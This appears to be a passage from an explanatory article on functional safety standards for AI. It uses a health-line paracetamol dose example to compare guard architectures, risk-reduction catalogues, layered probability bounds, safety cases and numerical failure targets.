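| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | The model's answers change how often users need the filter |
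| D | Separated so that it can't affect the safety function | A recipe assistant runs on a separate system |

The report identifies no adequate methods for class III technology at levels A, B or C. At level D, engineers can apply the risk reduction concepts in existing standards to technology of any class. A general language model probably belongs in class III. If so, the report's guidance is in effect to keep it away from the safety function.

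Separating the safety function from the model is difficult when the model's answer is the safety function. A health line could use an ordinary program to search each message for signs of an emergency and display the ambulance number. But if the model's answer appears below the number and contains advice not to worry, the two aren't separate. The service would have to withhold the model's answer whenever the program displayed the number.

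These standards are still changing. The technical report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will turn its guidance into requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect an AI system, and for AI that helps to develop safety functions. The German standards institute DIN lists the first part of TS 22440, which contains the requirements, as a project that began in February 2025. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition of IEC 61508. These standards mainly concern equipment, so few chatbots will ever need certification under them.

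The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) describes a gap between AI and conventional good practice. Developers build AI with methods very different from those that safety standards recommend, so they need other arguments to show that it is safe.

### Four alternatives and one wrong dose

Suppose a parent asks the health line how much liquid paracetamol to give a feverish child, and the hazard is an overdose. Each of the four main proposals would deal with this differently.

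Bloomfield and Rushby favour placing the untrusted model inside a system of simpler, conventional parts that engineers can check. On the health line, the model would never state a dose. An ordinary program would look up the dose by age and product, and a filter would block any other answer that contained an amount of medicine. A pharmacist could check all 24 results, for eight age bands and three products, in an afternoon, but no comparable check exists for free text.

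The weak point is the information the program receives. A parent may write that her daughter is "nearly two" and has "the purple bottle". If the model turns those words into an age and a product, its mistakes carry over into the lookup. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same problem in cars, where a reliable guard is of little use if it depends on the AI's mistaken picture of the road. They are even more sceptical of protections trained into the model itself, which share its errors. The health line can avoid the problem by asking the parent to choose the age and product from a menu, though this makes the answer slightly slower.

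For driving, Bloomfield and Rushby propose several guards, each suited to a narrow set of conditions called a micro-ODD, and a detector that selects the right one. The health line could likewise use the lookup for doses and a fixed message for chest pain. But it would then depend on the detector to recognise the situation, and it would have no simple guard for a question such as whether a rash looks serious.

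Gutfraind and Bier draw on a catalogue of more than 100 ways that nuclear engineering, medicine and other fields reduce risk without first estimating it. One is a margin of safety, such as building a lift to carry more than its stated load. The health line could similarly recommend the lower end of the permitted dose range, although some children would then stay feverish for longer. Another is a "checkride", in which an examiner observes a pilot in flight. For the health line, a pharmacist could test a new version on difficult dose questions before release.

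Gutfraind and Bier describe an earlier project in which reviewers applied the catalogue to a system that answered questions from a collection of documents and sometimes made things up. The reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and the team had already considered or used another 31%. The catalogue is a good source of ideas, but those percentages don't measure how much any strategy reduced errors. The approach also gives the board no way to tell when it has done enough. Gutfraind and Bier expect organisations to move towards using probabilities as they collect data.

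**A bound for each layer.** Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose a separate probabilistic guarantee for each stage of an AI agent's work. Their example is a care-home robot asked to visit three rooms. The first layer checks its plan against the instructions and the home's rules. The second checks the surroundings, and blocks one visit because a clinical procedure is under way in that room. The third controls the robot's movements. Each guarantee assumes that the earlier layers have done their job, so the probabilities combine by the chain rule:

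chance that all three hold = chance that the first holds × chance that the second holds if the first does × chance that the third holds if the first two do

Even if only the separate failure rates are known, the overall failure rate can't exceed their sum. For the dose question, suppose the service misreads the age or product in 0.05% of cases, fails to notice that the child is outside the permitted group in 0.1%, and displays the wrong dose in 0.05%. At most 0.2% of cases then go wrong, even if the failures have a common cause. Adding the rates doesn't require the assumption of independence that makes multiplying them risky. The rates add up because each layer checks something different and doesn't catch the others' mistakes.

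The bound is only as reliable as the estimates of the three rates. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a satisfactory way to estimate such rates from runs that aren't independent, or to maintain a guarantee as conditions change. Their argument for exactly three layers also concerns agents that act in the world, and a service that only displays text has no movements for the third layer to control.

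A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The top claim might be that the health line doesn't recommend an overdose of paracetamol for any child in the permitted group. Supporting claims would be that only the lookup can display a dose, that its table matches national guidance, and that parents choose the right product from the menu.

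Bloomfield and Rushby's version requires the writers to record every serious doubt and either answer it or accept it openly as a remaining risk. One doubt here is that the model might write "two spoonfuls", which a filter that looks for numbers and millilitres would miss. Another is that a parent might pick the wrong bottle from the menu, a doubt that only a trial with real parents could answer.

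A safety case can also combine kinds of evidence that don't fit into one calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby compare two arguments that a civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb. One is that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material, and the other is a calculation showing that an explosion is very unlikely. The first is much stronger. Similarly, proof that the model's text can't reach the dose display is stronger evidence than 1,500 correct answers. But a safety case doesn't create evidence. Its writers also naturally look for support for what they already believe, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a counter-case, in which someone argues that the system is unsafe.

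The lookup provides most of the protection against a wrong dose, and the safety case is the best place to explain why the lookup is sufficient and what could still go wrong. The layer bounds add little until someone has measured the rates. For a hazard with no simple guard, such as a misjudged rash, the deployer has to rely much more on tests, margins and human review.

### Where numerical targets still work

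Bloomfield and Rushby roughly equate weak assurance with one failure in 1,000, modest assurance with one in a million and strong assurance with one in a billion. The health line's 0.2% target for emergencies is at the weak end. At that level, a deployer can test directly and doesn't need the extra confidence that an aircraft manufacturer gets from careful development. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that properly designed statistical tests may be enough for systems with modest requirements, but they don't count typical AI benchmarks as such tests.

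The car industry is also trying to allocate numerical targets to AI. According to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), Chinese and American experts are leading work on an international standard for AI in vehicles. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said that automated driving may have at most one incident in 10,000 operating hours, and that engineers must divide this figure among AI subsystems in different scenarios. Li didn't define "incident", so the figure can't be compared with the industry's existing limits for hardware. The plan at least applies to a system with a purpose narrow enough for its developers to describe the scenarios.

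| Deployment | Use of a numerical target |
|---|---|
| Tool that copies details from forms into a database | Works well, because staff can check the answers and the mix of forms changes slowly |
| Shop's support assistant | Works for wrong refunds, and for emergencies if the deployer writes its own test cases |
| Health line | Works for each listed type of emergency, as long as the deployer keeps measuring demand |
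| Companion chatbot | Works poorly for single answers, because harm can build up over months |
| General assistant | Works for particular hazards that the provider can count, but not for total harm |
| Model that could help someone make a biological weapon | Doesn't work for misuse, because attackers adapt and one success could be catastrophic |

The provider of a general assistant can move some requests to a higher row of this table. When a user asks about a child's fever, for example, the assistant could hand the conversation to a narrower health service with its own domain, safeguards and targets. The provider would then have to measure how often the assistant fails to recognise such questions.
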